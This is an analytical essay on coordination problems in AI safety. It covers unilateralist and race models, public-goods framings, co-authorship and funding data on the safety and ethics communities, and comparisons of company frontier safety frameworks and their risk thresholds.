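Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which tells agents who could each act alone to be less willing to do so. One way to follow it is to share evidence and reasons before deciding. That takes time, the agents may not know who the others are, and discussing whether to reveal dangerous information may itself reveal it. Another way is for each agent to consider what it would mean to be the only one in favour, and to demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one example, the best threshold for acting rises from zero for a lone agent to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. But agents must then guess how many others there are and reason more carefully than most people do.

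They can also defer to a law, a vote or an appointed decision-maker, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they paused recombinant DNA research until a conference could agree on guidelines. Deferring to national law leaves the same problem between countries, because the most permissive country may still go ahead. A vote requires deciding who can take part. If only those able to act can vote, the electorate excludes the people who would bear the consequences and anyone who gave up the capability because it seemed too dangerous.

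The principle can also suppress people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably opposed doing so. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a wider electorate might have approved of the leak. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also acknowledges that conformity could help already powerful groups act together. A rule allowing employees of AI companies to disclose dangers only with their colleagues' consent would prevent some necessary warnings as well as some reckless leaks.

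*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that the unilateralist's curse depends on people following their first impressions. An agent's choice makes a difference only if everyone else has declined to act, which is a reason to think the action is bad. But if everyone reasoned this way and always held back, their restraint would no longer be evidence that the action is bad. In equilibrium, people with a favourable impression therefore act only some of the time.

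The post gives the example of fifteen people who must decide whether to write a risky paper and whose impressions are right 75% of the time. If each acts on a favourable impression with a probability of about 15%, the post's formulas give a harmful paper a 43% chance of being published, compared with 99% if everyone follows first impressions. A good paper then has an 18% chance of going unpublished. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so careful reasoning by each person helps, but much less than talking to each other.

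Existing institutions may already limit the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that a chemist who is too optimistic about a new drug does little harm, because later trials are meant to catch the mistake. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three categories.

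The model of the unilateralist's curse best fits safety researchers deciding whether to publish a dangerous finding, since there are many of them and they mostly want the same thing. It fits companies less well. A company usually profits from a release, so it may go ahead out of self-interest rather than because it has misjudged the public good. The model also fits states less well, since they often want different things. A harmful release by one party would be good evidence of the curse only if several others had already considered the same step and declined for safety reasons, and if there were some sign that the party shared their aims.

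### Races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, whereas in the unilateralist's curse nobody is trying to beat anyone else. Each team has a capability $c$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

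A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival succeeds, where $e$ is the teams' enmity. At $e = 1$, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. When the parameter $\mu$ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Consider first teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But if it was going to win anyway, which has probability $1/n$, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, and this costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the cost balance when

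$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if this is more than 1. Adding teams makes each one less careful, because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

The paper also solves the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where everyone knows everyone's. Its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | Importance of skill $\mu$ | Know nothing | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
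|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

These outcomes can be coordination failures even when judged only by the teams' own payoffs. With two teams, $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 1$, teams that know only their own capability each have an expected payoff of 0.33, compared with 0.75 if both took full precautions.

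The danger is lower when teams' aims are closer together, so merging projects or sharing the benefits should help. Having fewer teams usually helps too, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the winner of a large field is seldom weak.

More surprisingly, knowing how capable each team is can increase the danger. When nobody knows who is ahead, every team has a fair chance of winning, so each has something to lose by being careless. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to take fewer precautions to stay ahead.

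This result counts against the assumption that sharing information always helps, but its scope is narrow. Risk is lowest when teams do not know even their own abilities, which a company can hardly arrange, so the practical choice is whether to keep progress private or make it public. In the table, making it public reduces the risk from 56% to 42% when skill matters little, but raises it from 3% to 10% when skill matters more. The model also covers only information about who is ahead, so it is not a reason to withhold a safety technique or a test for dangerous abilities.

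The teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other later, so no team can reward a rival's restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate, and both face a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. If the risk is low, they race. If it is intermediate, both racing and restraint are stable, much as in a stag hunt. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

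But openness does not always help here either. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long, both firms may race until disaster. Yet if each moderately trusts that the other is rational, shortening the delay somewhat can make things worse, because each would rather wait to see the other stop than stop first. Detection has to be fast enough to remove the advantage of waiting.

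Recent models also differ on how much a single careful firm can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that adding firms shifts the industry's resources from safety to speed. With enough firms, all of them race to build artificial general intelligence even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds, because a rival's disaster would harm it anyway. According to a summary from their university, UChicago Harris (2026), a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too.

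Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic, finding that rivals slow only part of the way to the coordinated pace and that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all. In Gan's main example, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts, and assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Publishing how far along each company is would intensify the race, but Gan finds that if the companies all published their capability research immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace because nobody could then get ahead.

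All these models assume a prize for being ahead. According to a critique published by Lawfare, AI competition has no finish line, knowledge leaks quickly to rivals, and early leaders in AI products have few lasting advantages. If so, racing is less worthwhile than the models suggest, but companies that wrongly believe in a decisive prize may race anyway. Competition can also slow deployment, because firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition*.

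The race models fit companies that must give up speed to be safe and that expect large rewards for leading. They may also fit states. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security depends on its capability relative to its opponent's, so a state becomes less secure if it pauses while its opponent continues. The race models barely apply to safety groups, which seldom have a dangerous system of their own to rush.

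If a company shortens its safety tests when a competitor gets close and restores them once it is comfortably ahead, that is better evidence of a race than fast development, since a company with no rivals might also hurry. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern in a game where pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind, and less often when they were ahead. But each player's unsafe choices raised only that player's own risk, whereas the models are about disasters that harm everyone.

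### Weakest links and best shots

A company that refuses to race may still be in danger from another company's carelessness. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes public goods by how individual contributions combine. If party $i$ contributes $x_i$, the amount that everyone enjoys is

$$X_{\text{weakest link}} = \min(x_1, \ldots, x_n), \qquad X_{\text{best shot}} = \max(x_1, \ldots, x_n).$$

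Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and a determined thief would have a 10% chance of stealing from each of the first two and a 40% chance of stealing from the third. A thief who knows which company is weakest will target it and succeed 40% of the time. If one of the more secure companies spends heavily to cut its own risk of theft from 10% to 1%, the thief's chance of success is still 40%. Cutting the weakest company's risk to 10% would lower the thief's chance to 10%.

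Real cases may be less extreme. If the thief tries all three companies and the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 51% of the time. The careful company's extra spending reduces this to 47%, and helping the weakest company reduces it to 27%.

Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short by less for weakest-link goods than for ordinary public goods. A party that contributes less than the others directly reduces its own protection, and nobody else can make up the difference. Laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* supported the theory's prediction that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods.

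Problems arise when the parties differ or do not know each other's plans. Suppose better security would cost a small developer 2 and be worth only 1 to it, but would be worth 5 to each of two larger companies. The small developer will not pay for it, so the larger companies would gain by paying for it themselves. But a developer that expects such help has a reason to delay paying for its own protection. Uncertainty also causes losses. Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that when the parties know only their own costs, there are several equilibria and even the best is inefficient.

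Weakest-link models fit companies when an attacker can choose where to strike, or when any one of several AI models would be enough to cause the harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model. Strict safeguards on a closed model achieve little against a user who can download a similar one. Weakest-link models also fit states if developers can move to the country with the loosest rules. They do not fit harms that stay with a careless company's own users, such as those from a biased hiring tool, because other companies' precautions still protect their own users.

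One could test the weakest-link explanation by measuring how total misuse changes when a single company tightens its safeguards. The explanation fits if misuse moves to less protected AI models and the total hardly changes. A substantial fall in the total would mean the company's effort was worth much more than the explanation implies.

Much safety research is closer to a best-shot good, because everyone can use a method once somebody has discovered and published it. If five teams each have an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. The same calculation applies in the unilateralist's curse, but here one success helps everyone, so working separately does less harm.

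Free riding is still worst for best-shot goods. Suppose a testing tool would cost 4 to build and be worth 3 to each of ten organisations. No organisation would build it alone, even though it would be worth 30 in total. If it were worth 5 to each, any of them could profitably build it, but each would prefer to wait for another to do so. The organisations need someone to pay for the tool, such as a charity or government, but they do not need a common research method. A tool that many organisations say they would use but none will fund would be a sign of this problem.

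Discovering a safeguard may also be a best-shot problem while adopting it is a weakest-link problem. One team can find a way to stop models from helping with weapons, but if an attacker can use any capable model, the protection depends on the last developer to adopt it.

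## What publication and funding data show about separate communities

A safeguard that one team discovers helps other teams only if they hear about it and can use it. Many complaints about a divided field are about a lack of this kind of contact, especially between the AI safety and AI ethics communities. Publication records show who writes papers together and grant records show who funds the work, but neither shows directly whether anyone repeats that work.

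### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or security. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. This let in many irrelevant papers, so they used a language model to screen titles and abstracts and remove papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

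Each paper's score is its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. Authors are scored the same way from all their papers. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between means mixed. Only 9.5% of the papers are mixed, compared with 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network analysis, which includes only authors with at least two papers.

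In the study, 83.1% of co-author links join two people from the same community. This share is a measure of homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. It would be about 50% if the two communities were about the same size and people chose co-authors at random.

The 83.1% figure is hard to interpret because half the authors are mixed. Roytburg and Miller describe it as collaboration between authors who focus exclusively on safety or on ethics. But under their labelling rule, an exclusive safety author and an exclusive ethics author can never share a paper, because it would count towards both scores and make at least one author mixed. Among exclusive authors, homophily would therefore be 100% by definition. The separate rates for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) also fit the overall rate exactly if every author is on one side or the other. The study therefore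 seems to have assigned the mixed authors to sides, but it does not explain how. Someone who writes slightly more about safety than about ethics may count as a safety researcher.

The labels also create some homophily by themselves, because they come from the same papers that create the links. Suppose researchers each write three papers with three different sets of colleagues, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Each researcher belongs to the side with most of their papers. Two people who wrote a safety paper together are each on the safety side unless both their other papers are about ethics, so each is on it with probability 0.75. The chance that they are on the same side is

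$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%,$$

although nobody prefers either topic or either kind of colleague. Roytburg and Miller check their result by shuffling the labels at random, which would give 50% in this example and so would make the coin tosses look like a preference. Their 83.1% is well above 62.5%, so there is probably some real separation, but less than a comparison with shuffled labels suggests.

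Roytburg and Miller also trace chains of co-authors between the two sides. The 1% of authors with the most collaborators lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains, but the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific authors who connect everybody, whatever their field. Roytburg and Miller instead take the 58.0% as a sign that contact depends on a few critical brokers. They also call these connections extremely fragile because removing the 100 best-connected authors reduces the top 1%'s share to zero, but the same happens in the shuffled network.

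Another test asks how many pairs of authors a chain of a given length can connect:

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that five steps connect only 16.9% of cross-community pairs, compared with 21.5% when they shuffle the labels. Yet five steps connect an even smaller share of pairs of ethics authors. At seven steps, the gap between cross-community pairs and the average for pairs within a community is no longer statistically significant. The table suggests a fairly dense network of safety authors and a looser one of ethics authors, rather than two closed camps.

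The 21.5% benchmark is also doubtful. Shuffling labels leaves every link in place, so the result should match the average over all pairs. The three figures for five steps average 21.5% only if more than 80% of authors are on the safety side, but the study's counts for the two sides are much more even. Perhaps the shuffle included the mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more links.

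### What co-authorship leaves out

A safety researcher can read and use fairness research without writing a paper with anyone who produced it. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this and say they measure social and institutional separation rather than a lack of intellectual exchange. They chose co-authorship over citations because citations are a noisier signal. They also argue that the division carries over into policy, but they do not measure this.

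The study excludes preprints and forum posts, where much safety work first appears. It covers only safety researchers who publish at academic conferences, so it could understate the full division. Its keywords have the opposite effect, because the safety list includes terms such as "interpretability" and "out-of-distribution", which many machine-learning researchers use without being interested in catastrophic risk.

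*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a second study, does include preprints. It compares 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of laboratories and research groups. One author sorted all the papers by risk and remedy, using only titles and abstracts. This showed both fields working on the problems of opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. The wording of their abstracts has also grown more alike, mostly because safety papers have moved towards the ethics average. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn, however, that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound similar.

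The two communities can study the same topic without duplicating work. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations of a model's decisions so that people can challenge them and hold someone accountable, while safety researchers want them in order to prevent failures. Almost no safety papers use methods that involve the people affected by a system in its design, and the ethics papers do not examine how to monitor a model's written reasoning. These gaps are a better argument for more contact than the shared topics are, because each community has methods that the other lacks.

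### Separate venues, training and funders

Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the AI safety community to a 1990s mailing list, the discussion site LessWrong and the effective altruism movement. The AI ethics community grew out of university and company research on fairness and bias in the mid-2010s. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, became one of the ethics community's main venues, while the safety community has no peer-reviewed conference of its own.

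AI safety has its own training programmes instead. The best known is MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online publication Transformer, which covers AI, reports that applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years and that a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for much of this training. Transformer and Justen's employer both disclose that they receive money from Coefficient Giving, the largest of these donors.

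Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what thirteen funders give, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
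| Six smaller funders | about 32 | about 93 |

Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and is on course for about 54% in 2026. These shares are rough because some money appears twice, when one funder gives through another, and because Coefficient Giving's billion for 2026 covers catastrophic risks in general, not only AI. The list also leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams, so it shows how concentrated funding is only within philanthropy.

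Grantees are gaining less independence than the falling share suggests. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, is also providing $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and some of the money for Lightcone Commons. Much of the expected new money comes from the AI industry. The technology news site TNW cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. It argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. A fall in those valuations could hurt many funders at once.

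The evidence that funders shape research choices is mostly anecdotal. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He advises donors for a living and says this gives him a conflict of interest. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as blaming the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability on Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. But interpretability also attracts researchers for scientific reasons, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the influence of funding an open question.

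Funders influence which organisations exist. Coefficient Giving writes in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that when it thinks an organisation is missing, it considers it part of its job to help create one. This can fill gaps, but a gap the funder overlooks may stay empty. A grantee with several large backers depends less on any one of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by a safety research organisation, lists five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving.

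Having more funders would also create problems. Lewars mentions that two grantmakers sometimes unintentionally make large grants to the same organisation, and that a harmful project needs only one enthusiastic backer, as in the unilateralist's curse. He thinks a handful of large funders who share information would avoid most of this. The number of funders may matter less than the number of people who choose the grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists whose giving depends mostly on a tiny number of advisers.

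### Insularity and the case for more organisations

An article in Transformer argues that a small community that trains, funds and reviews itself may mistake groupthink for truth. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. If this is common, the duplication is wasteful, because people who don't know about earlier work can't use their own to check it. But the article gives no count of cases. It also reports the main defence, which is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety evaluator Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere.

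Hobbhahn (2023), in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, argued that the field was too small rather than too scattered. He guessed that there were 2 to 20 capable people for every available position, based on his impressions from hiring and from other programmes' rejections. He thought new groups could usefully spend a year or so replicating or extending other people's work while they learned. On that view, some repetition is training, and many of these people would otherwise do no safety work. He had recently founded Apollo and admitted that he was biased.

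Later evidence supports part of his argument. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving estimated in December 2025 that perhaps most useful activities had no significant project behind them, "let alone multiple". The funder launched *Project Tailwind* in September 2026 to find founders for some of them. However, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations lacked senior researchers to supervise junior ones. New organisations led by the same few senior people would not relieve that shortage, at least until they had trained more senior researchers.

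The two positions are compatible. Researchers can crowd into interpretability, partly for the credit, while nobody works on other problems. New organisations would help if they worked on those neglected problems, but they would do little to reduce insularity if they hired from the same programmes and applied to the same funders.

### The missing measure of duplicated work

Nobody appears to have measured how much work AI risk organisations duplicate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list avoiding duplication among the benefits of mapping the two fields, but do not estimate how much there is. In spring 2026, a contractor tried to map every AI safety organisation for MATS, and described the work in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026). The contractor counted staff and spending but did not compare the organisations' projects. Even the headcount was difficult, because some people hold positions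 at several organisations.

Funders may be best placed to measure overlap between projects, since they see plans before anyone has done the work. For example, Lightcone Commons takes in applications originally sent to three other funding schemes. Funders could compare such proposals to see how often teams plan the same project. They could then tell those teams about each other and record which ones change their plans, to learn how much of the overlap was unwanted.

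## What comparisons of risk lists and company safety policies show

Published documents are easier to compare than research projects. Comparing lists of AI risks shows whether people mean the same thing by the same words, and comparing company safety policies shows how much the companies have promised.

### Lists of AI risks

Researchers, companies and governments have written dozens of lists of AI risks, and they often use the same word for different things. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to government surveillance. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the lists in one database, hosted by MIT, which holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

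The team searched research databases in April 2024, followed up citations and asked experts, which produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these with software that predicts relevance, and stopped when further screening seemed unlikely to find much. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025 experts had suggested another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified. Some of these additions may be older documents that the first search missed, so the growth from 43 to 74 does not show how fast people are writing new lists.

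The team took existing classifications, tried to sort the risks into them, and changed whatever did not fit. One of the two resulting classifications is by cause, and records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The other is by type of harm, with seven domains and 24 subdomains. For example, a criminal using a chatbot to write scam emails is a human-caused, intentional, post-deployment risk in the subdomain of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

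A typical document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and coverage ranges from 1 to 20. The average subdomain therefore appears in about a third of the documents, but risks from interacting AI systems appear in only 7% and the welfare of AI systems in 3%. The team excluded documents about a single category of risk or a single industry, so even lists meant to be broad leave out a lot. Some have good reason to, such as those that deal only with language models. A partial list does harm mainly when somebody treats it as complete, and the repository has no data on how often that happens.

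The repository leaves out books, theses, and documents in languages other than English. It also does not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks interact, so a user can see that a list is missing a risk but can't tell whether the omission matters.

Slattery and colleagues had also not tested whether independent users would classify the same risk in the same way. This is a serious omission for a tool that aims to provide a common language. If a chatbot gives a patient bad medical advice, one auditor might file the case under false information and another under overreliance. They would then share a list but still be unable to compare their records. Asking people at several organisations to classify the same hundred risks would be an easy way to find out.

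### What company policies share

Companies' frontier safety frameworks cover a much narrower range of risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and how the company will update the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven include a commitment to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities.

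Eleven of the policies mention biological or chemical weapons and eleven mention cyberattacks or malware, but only six mention AI that automates AI research. Just two, Cohere's and NVIDIA's, list discrimination, a central concern of the AI ethics community.

These counts show that the companies have adopted a similar outline, but they don't measure how demanding each policy is. METR stresses that some policies differ substantially.

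### Where the thresholds differ

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the wording of the thresholds at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In July 2026 the three companies' thresholds for cyber risk were roughly as follows:

| Company and level | What a model must be able to do | Compared with a world without generative AI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | No |
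| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | No |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Yes |
| Anthropic | No threshold | Not applicable |

A model can cross one company's threshold but not another's. Suppose a model finds software flaws automatically, but defenders use it to fix the flaws as fast as attackers find them. It would meet OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns what the model can do, but it might not meet Google DeepMind's, which concerns how much harm the model adds.

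Two models from April 2026 were tested on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. The difference could be luck, but no earlier model in the comparison had completed the attack. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview would also have met OpenAI's definition of High, according to Anterola and colleagues, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

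Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026), but nobody could have predicted that decision from the company's thresholds.

The companies agree more about biological weapons. At the lower level, all three are worried about a model that helps people with modest skills or resources, but OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. At the upper level, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a threshold for helping experts create new kinds of weapon, but Google DeepMind has none.

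Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is twice the normal rate of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. OpenAI's is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is vague because it doesn't specify how much faster progress must be.

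### A procedure for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that outsiders could check and that companies could exceed. For deliberate misuse, they start from expected harm. Each type of attack $j$ has a number of attempts per year $N_j$, a chance of success $P_j$ and an average harm $h_j$. The harm that AI adds is

$$\Delta H = s_r \sum_j \left(N_j P_j h_j - N_{0,j} P_{0,j} h_{0,j}\right),$$

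where the zeros mark the values without AI. The factor $s_r$ depends on who can use the model, and is 1 for public access through a company's servers.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If AI increases this to 1,500 attempts with a 12% success rate, the expected harm rises to $180 million, so AI adds $80 million. Restricting access enough to reduce $s_r$ to 0.1 would cut the added harm to $8 million.

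Using this method, the paper estimates that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of cyber harm a year. Access would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level to reduce this to $1 billion. These figures are very uncertain. The baseline of $500 billion for all cybercrime could be too high by a factor of five or too low by a factor of two, and many of the other inputs are the team's own guesses. The estimate also leaves out any help AI gives defenders.

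Partly for this reason, the lowest cyber threshold they propose does not depend on the dollar estimates. A model crosses it if it completes the simulated network attack at all within a fixed computing budget. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have crossed it, so their makers would have had to respond in the same way.

The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the result. But with the type of interval it uses, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time would be much more likely to cross the threshold in 20 attempts than in 10, so companies would have to agree on the number of attempts. Otherwise, a company could avoid the threshold by testing less. Requiring two or three successes would keep one lucky run from deciding the result, but it would also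 miss more models that are capable.

The paper proposes no working threshold for biological weapons. The three companies' wording at the lower level is similar enough for a shared definition, but no available test is at once hard enough for current models, validated by several organisations and relevant to the whole process of making and using a weapon. AI models already do very well on tests of planning and knowledge, while the practical stages are harder to measure and may still stop most attackers. A shared definition would achieve little until someone develops a better test.

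For automated research, the team reconciles OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording by comparing how much extra progress each implies. A year at twice the normal rate produces one extra year of progress, and so do three months at five times the normal rate. They therefore propose a common threshold of five times the normal rate for at least three months, measured by an index of many benchmarks. Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, because Anthropic's models improved at about 2.7 times the normal rate in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

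The two thresholds are not equivalent at other speeds. A company that progressed at three times the normal rate for a year would gain two extra years of progress. That is well past Anthropic's threshold if AI was responsible, but it would never meet the common one. The proposal is meant as a minimum, so Anthropic could keep its stricter rule.

### Vague commitments

Company policies can follow the same outline and still promise little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for limited information, 50% for moderate detail, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for excellent treatment and 100% for exemplary treatment. A company that writes "we may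 consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will".

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The team admits that the scoring involves judgement. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the policy of G42, which came third. They scored only what the policies contain, so a company with good practices would score badly if its policy described few of them.

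The policies were especially weak on risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Some companies describe the harm they want to avoid. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But no company says how likely such a harm must be to become unacceptable. OpenAI's definition would fit a company that accepts a yearly chance of one in a thousand as well as one that accepts only one in a million.

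This might be strategic ambiguity, or it might reflect immature science, since nobody can yet confidently calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues offer some evidence on how much the science explains. They combined the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. For risk analysis, the combined score was only 39%, compared with a median of 17%, so even the best policies had little for others to copy. For governance, the combined score was 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

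A lack of scientific knowledge does not easily explain the governance gap, because companies already know how to appoint a risk officer or ask internal auditors to check a policy. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, since the highest of twelve subjective scores tends to be too high. A company may also leave out auditors to avoid paying for them, rather than to keep its policy vague.

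The timing of changes in wording is better evidence. If a policy's wording loosens as the company's models approach a threshold, the change is hard to explain by immature science, because better tests should make the wording more precise.

xAI's policy is the clearest case of loosening. The draft of February 2025 had specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August 2025 did not. In between, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds. The company also replaced "would" with "may" in several places, and changed a promise to immediately notify law enforcement into a statement that it might do so. One company's revision can't establish a pattern, but immature science does not explain this revision well, because xAI had already written specific thresholds in its draft.

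Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision is harder to interpret. It removed the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress from its threshold for automated research, and it merged two cyber thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks into one that has none. These changes made the policy vaguer, but Stelling and colleagues do not report that a model was about to cross the old thresholds.

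### Revisions in 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision removed the company's promise to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change, which makes it easier to judge than a silent edit. The revision also dropped the cyber category, two months before Mythos Preview appeared. The timing looks bad, and cyber tests are the most developed. But the old policy had never set a cyber threshold and had said only that the right one was unclear.

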